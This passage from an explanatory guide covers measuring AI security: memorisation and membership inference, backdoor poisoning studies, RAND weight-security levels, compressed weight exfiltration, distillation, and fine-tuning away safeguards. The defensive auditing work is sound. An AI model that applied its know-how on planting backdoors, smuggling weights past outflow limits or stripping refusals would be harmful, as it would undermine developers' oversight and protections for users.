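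Ahmed and colleagues used a looser measure, the share of a whole book that a model reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak the Claude and GPT models first. These figures come from the most productive settings they found for each model, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the models. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Results for a famous novel are also a poor guide to the risk for a patient's letter, since countless websites quote the novel and the letter may occur only once. The results do show that safeguards on a finished product can fail to stop it from reproducing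 memorised text.

The source of extracted text can be hard to find. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that an extracted passage must have been in the training data, but not necessarily in the collection the tester had in mind. If the hospital group's assistant recites a paragraph about fasting before surgery, the paragraph may come from a patient's file or from a public leaflet. If it recites a live record it has just opened, the leak did not come from the training data, and prompt injection tests are the right way to look for it.

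Canaries avoid this confusion. A canary is an invented piece of text that the tester plants in the training data, so the model cannot have learned it anywhere else. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, did this in a setting close to the running example. They trained Google's Gemma 3 model, in its 12-billion-parameter version, further on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They wrote 6,000 canaries of each type they wanted to compare, planted a random half and kept the other half as a control. For membership inference, they scored each canary by how much more probable it had become during the further training:

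score = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

To measure extraction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and checked whether it could produce the next ten. They then counted the planted canaries the model completed and subtracted the number of unplanted ones it completed, because a model can guess the end of "please do not hesitate to contact" without having memorised anything.

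The choice of canary changed the results considerably. Strings of random tokens are unique, but in most of the tests the model memorised them less readily than odd, half-sensible text that a language model had written at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more random. The most unusual text gave the strongest membership results, while more ordinary text was easier to extract. An auditor who plants only random strings could therefore underestimate leakage. Mitchell and colleagues also tested keeping the model private and publishing only artificial emails written by it. This gave a good deal of protection, but they could still detect many canaries and reconstruct some by training another model on the emails.

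Their main results come from canaries that appeared ten times each and made up 6.4% of the training data, so a letter that appears once should leak less. Repeated canaries can still show how a secret that appears in many letters, such as a family's genetic condition, might leak, without exposing a real family. The hospital group could plant invented patients' letters in the training data for the model it will deploy, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and repeat the test after every update. They call a low-leakage result "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and advise using differential privacy as well.

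If a canary contains a random code, auditors can report its exposure, for which Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, give this formula:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

The rank is the code's position when the tester sorts all possible codes from most to least probable, using the probabilities the model assigns. A planted four-digit code that ranks first out of 10,000 has an exposure of 13.3, and one that ranks 5,000th has an exposure of 1. Exposure rises as a code becomes easier to guess, even before the model would recite it outright.

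### Whether membership inference works on language models

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models. Several groups reported an AUC of around 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen document from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen document from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. But many of these tests took the outside documents from after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed by detecting mentions of recent events. In one re-examination, classifiers that had no access to the model beat the published attacks.

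Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the attacks were too weak or the task was too hard. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly, using random splits instead of cutoff dates. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 whenever they trained a model in the usual way, with one pass through a dataset suited to its size. Ten passes through the same data raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797.

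*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about single documents. The researchers repeated the last stage of general training for OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and code. Their only change was to add one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They used the institute's original model, which was trained on neither document in any pair, as a near-identical comparison. Most of their results concern 4,832 pairs of new documents, where the chosen document was inserted once.

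Training on a document usually left a trace. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. The standard attack had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with the twin model for comparison, which no real attacker would have. Attacks that used no comparison model were barely better than chance.

With a separate threshold for each type of text, Banaei and colleagues identified 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The detection rate also rose with repetition, from 6% for papers inserted once to 14% for those inserted twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times, although each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. It was easier still to detect that the model had trained on a set of documents, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80%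 chance of doing so.

These findings are less reassuring for the bank and the hospital group than for the developer of a general model. Organisations that adapt a model to their own correspondence may train on a small collection several times, and much of it consists of short, repetitive messages. An attacker who obtains the adapted model may also be able to download the original for comparison. A stranger who can only exchange messages with the assistant is much less able to carry out these attacks, because most of them need the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

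Banaei and colleagues also found that training the model on some scientific papers raised the probability it assigned to papers it had never seen, and that this effect was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. If the hospital group's auditors compare the letters used for training with letters from a different hospital, they may mistake the effect of training on local phrasing for leakage. The comparison letters should come from the same clinics and years as the training letters.

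Membership and extraction results can't substitute for each other. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with a 90% chance of success would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. An auditor may therefore find that an attacker can tell whether a patient's letter was in the training data but has no realistic way to make the model output it.

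### Measuring a backdoor

The basic test metric for tampering is the backdoor success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The second is the loss of normal accuracy, which is how much worse the poisoned model performs on ordinary inputs than the same model trained on clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds a third, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model still behaves normally.

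As an illustration, the bank's testers plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the assistant that should make it file any email containing a certain odd phrase as routine. They then test the copy on 200 suspicious emails, each with and without the phrase. It files 190 as routine with the phrase and 10 without it. The backdoor success rate is 95%, but 5% of these emails would have been filed as routine anyway, so the testers should report both numbers. On ordinary emails, accuracy falls from 96.1% to 96.0%.

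The loss of accuracy is so small that the bank's routine quality checks would have missed the backdoor.

The success rate is also seriously limited because testers can calculate it only for a trigger they know. The exercise shows whether the bank's data filters and checks would catch a backdoor like the one the testers planted, but it can't rule out a backdoor planted by someone else.

### The 250-document study

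In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. If that percentage were 0.1%, for example, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is still an enormous amount of text.

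They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. They measured the attack's success by comparing how unpredictable the models' writing was with and without the trigger.

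The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The pattern held in smaller experiments with other backdoors. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Another, added during further training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the Llama experiments, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger. The Llama results are more relevant to the bank, which adapts an existing model rather than training one from scratch.

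The figure of 250 documents may not apply to every attack or model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complicated one, such as misusing a payment tool in particular circumstances, would need more documents. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether backdoors from general training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also assumed that the attacker had already got the documents into the training data. The study does show that, over the range tested, mixing the poisoned documents with more clean data did not dilute the attack.

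### Counting bad records and checking where data came from

A percentage limit on bad data can therefore mislead. Suppose two developers each allow up to 0.001% of their training text to come from unverified sources. At the average length of the poisoned documents in the study, that is about 70 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, fewer than the 100 that were too few for the attack to work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it is about 1,550 documents, six times as many as the attack needed. Both developers would pass the audit, but the limit would protect only the smaller model.

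The same problem affects data provenance coverage, the main control metric for tampering:

provenance coverage = records with a known and verified origin ÷ all training records

A record's origin is "known" if someone wrote down where it came from, and "verified" if someone checked. The bank might verify an old email by matching it to the copy in its mail archive. If it can do this for 499,000 of 500,000 emails, its coverage is 99.8%, with 1,000 emails of unverified origin. Auditors should ask for the number of unverified emails as well as the percentage, and should look at whether those emails have something in common, such as arriving in one batch from a contractor.

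Even full coverage would not make the data safe, because data with a known and verified origin can still contain an attacker's text. An email from a fraudster who holds an account at the bank is one example. Wikipedia is another, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set. A developer can store a cryptographic fingerprint of a web page when someone reviews it, then compare the fingerprint again when assembling the training data. This catches changes made after the review, such as those by the buyer of a lapsed domain.

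For the bank, a more useful metric may be the largest number of training records from any one outside sender. If one address supplied 3,000 of the 500,000 emails, its owner had ample opportunity to plant a backdoor, even though those emails make up only 0.6% of the data. The bank can limit how many emails it uses from each sender. This makes an attack harder but still possible, because an attacker can open many email accounts. Auditors should therefore also check for groups of near-identical messages from different addresses.

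## Measuring protection of the model against theft and alteration

An attacker who copies the weights of the bank's assistant can search the copy at leisure for traces of the emails used to train it. An attacker who changes the weights can alter how the assistant treats the bank's customers. Auditors can count many of the protections against both attacks. Developers and their critics often quote a security level from 1 to 5, which is harder to check.

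### RAND's five levels

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out how developers of the most capable models could protect them from theft. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Most of these attacks have worked against real organisations.

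RAND also sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by what they can spend on one operation. An attack potential score rates a single attack rather than an attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the capacity definitions, which are summarized below.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
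|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime group, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but much more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
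| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 |

RAND asked the experts to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for attackers of each operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attack it blocks was rated above 1. Eight attacks were rated 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company concerned only about criminals does not need to defend against them.

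The levels are cumulative. SL2 requires keeping weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 allows staff to access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products.

### Why a level is a judgement

If the bank claimed SL3, it would have to list every copy of the weights, go through the attacks feasible for a criminal group or an insider, and show a working defence against each attack. It would also have to justify any departure from RAND's list of measures. An auditor can check each of these steps, but whether the defences are good enough together is a matter of opinion.

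RAND describes its feasibility scores as a rough "center of mass" of expert views and reports that most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as a starting point, not a compliance regime.

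RAND also gives no probabilities in its definitions. An SL3 system, for example, is one that can "likely thwart" an OC3 attack. If "likely" means 90% and ten criminal groups each try once, independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A level that is adequate against one attack may therefore be inadequate for a well-known model that many groups try to steal.

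Counting the security measures a company has in place doesn't show how well its model is protected, because a thief needs only one way in. The company could implement 95% of the SL3 measures and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server.

Such a gap can go unnoticed for a long time. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a smaller case. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and this means of access remained available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April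 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. An auditor who saw only the 90-minute containment time would have judged the company's monitoring favourably, even though it had missed the problem for weeks.

### Two extensions of the scale

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, published a first draft of requirements for SL5, the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in 10 families as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls. NIST is developing separate additions for organisations that use AI in more ordinary ways. The SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so that developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

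The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks, each within a single building, that run only approved, signed code. Two authorised people must agree to sensitive operations, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Unlike RAND's original report, the draft is also meant to protect models from sabotage.

One practical weakness for auditors is that the draft requires companies to test whether data can be smuggled out, but lets each company decide how often to test and what outflow limit to set. Two developers could both meet the requirement with very different limits. Thiergart and colleagues also list questions they can't yet answer, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

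Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale in July 2026 to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. They identify 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attackers. An organisation can aim for one level for its weights and another for its insights.

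Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are small. Stealing a large model's weights requires moving an enormous file, but an engineer can give away a training technique in a conversation at a conference. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, and the measures for ISL5 include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A useful control metric is the number of people who know enough to reproduce a technique. The bank has few such secrets, but its supplier may have many.

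Brass-Gershovich and colleagues produced the feasibility ratings behind these levels by collecting yes-or-no ratings of each attack and converting them to a five-point scale. Twenty experts took part in the main workshop, ten of them remotely. A high score shows that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that any of them thought it easy.

### What developers claim and who has checked

Most leading developers don't publish a RAND level. Thiergart (May 2025) estimated in *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the April 2026 incident at Anthropic, puts them broadly at SL3. Both are informed estimates by outsiders, not audits. Google DeepMind has been more specific than most and said it had implemented SL2, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.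 The same article reports that xAI claimed enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, and calls the claim very implausible.

Anthropic has published more detail, but on its own scale, whose "AI Safety Level 3" is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and some insiders. RAND's OC3 includes a senior researcher who steals the weights, but Anthropic's 2025 standard covered only "basic" insiders. It excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, those who had access to the systems that process them or could request it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* objects that Anthropic narrowed its standard just before it had to meet it, presumably because it could not meet the earlier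 version.

Anthropic has since changed its policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. The policy also introduced a published roadmap of security and safety work, whose targets Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". An auditor can check progress towards these goals, but Anthropic would not violate a requirement by missing one.

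Developers of the most capable models who sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's OC3. The developer must then adopt measures that meet that goal. This gives an auditor a criterion, although the developer writes much of it.

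Outsiders have checked parts of this work. Anthropic says third parties audited the initial design of its Level 3 controls and suggested important improvements, but a design review can't show that the controls worked for a year. Anthropic also says it holds general security certificates that required audits, such as ISO 27001, though these don't establish resistance to a particular attacker. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed only the section on risks from automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Since April, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of these reports. It had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

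The security of a model's weights also depends on the company that owns the computers storing them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as safe as the data centres that hold them, and doubts that Anthropic could resist corporate spies at its own hosting companies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls. To test the objection, an auditor would have to examine the host's staff and buildings as well as Anthropic's. The bank runs its assistant on its own servers, but if it moved to a rented data centre, its audit would have to cover that data centre.

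### Counting who and what can read the weights

The most basic control metric is the number of people and machines that can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts said that weights cannot be secure unless developers sharply cut the number of authorised people, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

The access list usually understates how many people can copy a model's weights. At a hypothetical bank, seven accounts have permission to copy them. Another four belong to administrators who could give themselves that permission, and eleven employees can restore the nightly backup, which includes the weights. If no one is in more than one of these groups, 22 people can obtain a copy. The auditor should also count the machines that hold the weights, including test servers and old backups.

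Permanent access is riskier than temporary access. Anthropic requires an employee who needs the model's weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission later expires. An auditor should count both the people who can request access and the people who have it on an average day. The auditor could also sample past requests to check whether the second person ever refuses.

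Staffing and spending are easier to count but are much weaker evidence of protection. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range its standard had anticipated. This figure measures effort, and a company could reach it while leaving the model's weights on an unprotected server.

### Encryption in use and attestation

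Organisations commonly encrypt weights in storage and in transit over a network. Protecting the weights is harder while the model is running, because the chips need them decrypted. Confidential computing isolates data in use from the rest of the machine, so that even a server administrator can't read it. RAND places this measure at SL4.

The corresponding metric is the share of weights encrypted in use:

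share encrypted in use = running copies under confidential computing ÷ all running copies

If the bank runs 20 copies and protects 18, the share is 90%, but each of the other two contains the complete model. The bank has to protect all 20 to stop an attacker who controls any one of the servers. Even then, the result depends on the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is meant to resist, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection.

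Hardware attestation lets the owner of a model check a machine before giving it the key to the weights. The machine produces a signed record of its identity and the software it has loaded, and a separate service releases the key only if the record meets the owner's conditions. Attestation coverage is the share of key releases that followed a successful check. The count has to include releases that staff made by hand during an emergency, since those are most likely to have happened without a check.

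*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, the Weight Custody Manifest from the security company OPAQUE. A machine requests a single-use challenge and returns it with signed measurements of the running software. The key service then checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates have not been revoked, and the response is fresh. OPAQUE tried the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. Its public test suite has 91 checks, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Passing all 91 shows that a company's software follows the rules, but the company still has to test the machines it will use.

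An attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can also produce valid signatures. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, so a model can be stolen even when attestation coverage is 100%. Auditors can learn more by submitting false evidence, such as an expired certificate or altered software, and recording how often the service refuses to release the decryption key.

### How long the weights take to leave

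A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out. Large models have one advantage here, which is their size. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (TB) and the bank's connection carries 1 gigabyte (GB) a second, they leave in about 33 minutes. If the bank limits all outgoing data from those servers to 10 GB a day, the same transfer takes 200 days:

2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB a day = 200 days

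The 200-day estimate is for sending the weights at full size. If the thief compresses them to a quarter of that size, the transfer takes 50 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that thieves may be able to compress the weights considerably further. A company that compresses a model to serve customers needs it to run quickly afterwards, but a thief can accept damage to the model and repair it later with more training.

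Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter, compared with the usual 16. After a repair that used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was only 1.6% lower. Random weights that went through the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights. A larger model, compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter and repaired with much less text, scored 48.5% on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%.

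Brown and colleagues give a range of 16-fold to 100-fold compression, but they say only that the upper end may be possible. The evidence for it is weaker and comes largely from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals.

They also calculate the thief's chance of finishing the transfer undetected. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day and the transfer takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The table applies this formula to the 2 TB model and the 10 GB limit, with an illustrative 1% daily chance of detection.

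| Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 13% |
| 4-fold | 50 | 61% |
| 16-fold | 12.5 | 88% |
| 100-fold | 2 | 98% |

To keep the full 200 days against 16-fold compression, the bank would have to lower its limit to 625 megabytes a day. That limit may be practical for an assistant that sends short text replies, but not for a service that generates video. RAND's experts argued heatedly about outflow limits for this reason. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

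The calculation assumes that the thief can use the whole daily allowance. In the scenario Brown and colleagues studied, the thief has to hide the data in the model's ordinary replies to fake customer accounts, so only a fraction of the traffic is available and the transfer takes longer. But the constant 1% chance of detection is a guess, and an organisation with poor monitoring may have almost no chance of noticing the theft.

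Limits help much less with small models. An attacker could copy out a 20 GB model in two days under the same cap, even without compression. Thiergart and colleagues write that the model has to be substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, or the organisation needs a different control.

An auditor should therefore record the limit, the size of the weights after plausible compression, the resulting number of days, and how quickly the bank noticed unusual traffic in tests. The auditor also has to find the exceptions, because a backup connection without a limit or an employee with a portable drive would make the 200-day figure meaningless. In 2025, Anthropic called its outflow controls preliminary and said it was still reducing exceptions to its security controls.

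A watermark hidden in a model's weights may help the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues found this method inexpensive and reasonably robust. It supports an investigation after a theft but does not prevent the theft.

### Staged thefts

Control metrics describe the protections that should stop a thief, and a staged theft tests whether those protections work. For SL3, RAND recommends testing by a well-funded team of outside experts who can see the system's design and also act as an insider. For SL4, it also recommends repeated manual and automated attempts to steal the weights.

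The result depends heavily on where the team starts. If it starts outside the bank and fails to get in, the exercise does not test the outflow limit. It is more useful to start some exercises from a stolen employee account and others from a server that already holds the weights. Testers can use a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful theft does no harm.

For each attempt, the bank should record which control stopped it and how much data had left by then. Suppose the security team stops all ten attempts, but stops three of them only after 400 GB of the model's 2 TB has left. The bank should report those three as failures, because 400 GB would be the entire model if it had been compressed fivefold.

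Ten attempts is also a small sample. Even if all ten failed and were representative of real attacks, the result would be statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Real attackers will choose methods the testers didn't think of, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Copying a model through its answers

The controls on server access would not prevent model extraction, because the attacker needs only the model's answers. Developers call this distillation when the aim is to transfer a large model's abilities to another model. It is a normal technique when a company uses it on its own models. RAND counts both extraction and distillation among its 38 attack vectors.

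How much an attacker gains varies greatly. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the exact weights of a very simple classifier through its query interface, and other work that recovered the final layer of a language model. They add that models distilled through queries alone typically perform much worse than the original.

For a system that sorts messages into categories, the main test metric is agreement:

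agreement = test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer ÷ all test inputs

Two models can be equally accurate without agreeing, since each can be right 95% of the time and make different mistakes. Agreement matters more to a fraudster who wants to practise on a copy of the bank's email filter, because the copy has to make the same mistakes as the original. A competitor who only wants a good filter cares about accuracy.

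A copy's agreement with the original model is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an illustrative test, the bank's auditors send the assistant 50,000 emails, train a copy on its decisions, and find 94% agreement on 2,000 new emails. A model trained only on public examples already agrees on 88%, so the attack gained six percentage points. The auditors should also report agreement on suspicious emails separately, because thousands of easy newsletters can hide poor agreement on the messages a fraudster cares about.

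Written replies rarely match word for word, so testers compare scores on a set of tasks instead. If the original scores 80, and the attacker's model scores 50 before distillation and 65 afterwards, the attacker has closed half of the gap. Testers should also report the number of queries and their cost. If the copy needed 2 million queries at one cent each, the attacker spent $20,000 on answers and will compare that with the cost of developing the same ability independently.

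Limiting queries slows copying, and RAND recommends a limit for each set of login details at SL3. An attacker can avoid this limit by opening many accounts. If the bank allows 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker with 500 accounts can collect 2 million answers in four days. The supplier should therefore measure how many answers groups of linked accounts collect, as well as how many the busiest single account collects.

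This problem became a commercial and political dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. Counts of accounts and queries can be good evidence that someone collected answers systematically, but they don't measure how much the accused developer's model improved as a result. Measuring that would require training a second version of the model in the same way but without the disputed answers, which only the accused developer could do.

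### Detecting changes to the weights

RAND's 2024 security levels cover only the theft or copying of model weights. RAND states that protecting a model's integrity is important but outside the report's scope, so a bank could reach SL4 without having its protection against alteration tested. More recent proposals treat theft and alteration together. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a legal framework that would count both the theft of a powerful model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.

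The basic check is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. If anyone changes a single number in the weights, the fingerprint changes. The bank can record the fingerprint of the approved version, protect it with a signature, and compare it with the weights on every server:

integrity coverage = running copies whose weights match an approved fingerprint ÷ all running copies

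The frequency of checks matters as much as their coverage. If the bank checks its files once a week, an altered model could answer customers for almost seven days. Checking the file only when a server starts is also not enough, because an attacker who controls the server could change the weights in memory afterwards. Each compressed version of the model needs its own approved fingerprint, or it will trigger false alarms that staff will get used to ignoring.

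A match proves only that the weights are the ones the bank approved. If the model learned a backdoor from poisoned emails before approval, every matching copy will contain it. An attacker can also change the assistant's instructions or the program that runs it without changing the weights, so auditors should apply the same check to those files. They should also look at who can approve a new fingerprint, because one engineer who can both change the weights and approve the result could make altered weights pass the check.

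As with theft, testing the control against alteration is better than reading its description. An auditor could ask the bank to change one number in a copy of the model that doesn't serve customers, then record whether the system refuses to load the altered copy and whether anyone receives an alert.

### Removing the safeguards from an open model

Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and alter them. A bank can still use fingerprints to confirm that it has downloaded the genuine file, but the developer can no longer prevent changes to other copies. The relevant measure is then how much work it takes to remove the model's safeguards. Thiergart warned in 2025 that thieves could also remove the safeguards from a stolen model.

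Testers measure a model's tamper resistance by training it further on examples of the behaviour its developer tried to prevent. They record how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after this training, how many examples and how much computing they used, and whether the model still performs well on ordinary tasks. Without that last measurement, a model that now produces only nonsense would look dangerous because it no longer refuses, even though it is useless to an attacker.

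In an illustrative test, an open model refuses 98% of harmful requests. It refuses 60% after training on 100 examples and 4% after training on 1,000, with almost no loss of ordinary ability. Training on the 1,000 examples costs $50. The most informative result is the lowest cost at which the safeguards stopped working, because an attacker can choose the more effective method. For the same reason, testers should try several training methods and settings. A safeguard that survives one of them may fail if someone trains the model a little faster.

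An attacker can also remove a model's refusals and gain little. A model that never learned how to make a weapon may stop refusing and still give useless instructions, so testers have to check whether the answers are correct. This check distinguishes a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it and normally withholds it.

Anthropic's 2025 standard says that a model with published weights may be unable to pass tests of its safeguards against catastrophic misuse, because further training is likely to bypass or remove them easily. If an easier way to remove the safeguards appears later, the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. The result matters to the bank and the hospital group when they choose a model to build on, because their own training on old correspondence could accidentally weaken its safeguards. They should repeat the refusal tests on the version they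 deploy.

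## Measuring resistance to attacks through prompts and inputs

An attacker who can't reach the weights or the training data can still send inputs to the finished system. If the system is a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, auditors can count its wrong labels and sometimes prove that an attacker can't cause more. An assistant that writes replies and takes actions needs different measures.

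### Classifiers

Suppose the bank also uses a classifier that looks at photographed cheques and labels each one genuine or forged. Its ordinary accuracy is the share of test photographs it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each photograph in the most damaging way possible, within a stated limit. In symbols, a photograph x with correct label y counts only if

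f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε

One common measure of the size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its pixels. Robust accuracy is meaningless without ε, the maximum size of change allowed, because any classifier fails if the attacker can replace the whole image.

Testers can't try every possible change, so they run a program that searches for a damaging one. A better search might find damaging changes that this one missed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit. In an illustrative test with ε = 0.5, the classifier labels 960 of 1,000 cheques correctly before the attack and 610 during it. Its accuracy is 96% and its robust accuracy is at most 61%.

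Certified robustness supplies a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that no change within the limit alters the classifier's answer for a particular photograph. In one widely used method, randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common label as its answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability p, which must be more than half, then no change smaller than R can alter the answer:

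R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a label returned 90% of the time gives R = 0.64, which is enough to certify the photograph at ε = 0.5, but a label returned 80% of the time gives R = 0.42, which is too small. If the bank can certify 420 correctly labelled cheques, the true robust accuracy lies between 42% and 61%, provided the testers attacked the same noise-adding version of the classifier. Adding more noise increases R for a given p but also makes the cheques harder to read.

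Neither measure is easy to apply to language models. Text has no useful equivalent of a small change, since inserting "not" into a payment instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. The sender of a hostile email also has no original to stay close to and can write whatever works. Robust accuracy requires a correct answer for comparison, but an assistant can reply to a customer in thousands of acceptable ways.

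Researchers have proved narrower claims about text, for example that no swap of synonyms from a fixed list changes a classifier's output. The bank could use such a proof for the part of its assistant that sorts emails into routine and suspicious, but the proof wouldn't cover the replies the assistant writes or the payments it prepares. Testers have to run attacks on those parts and count how many succeed.

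### One attempt and many

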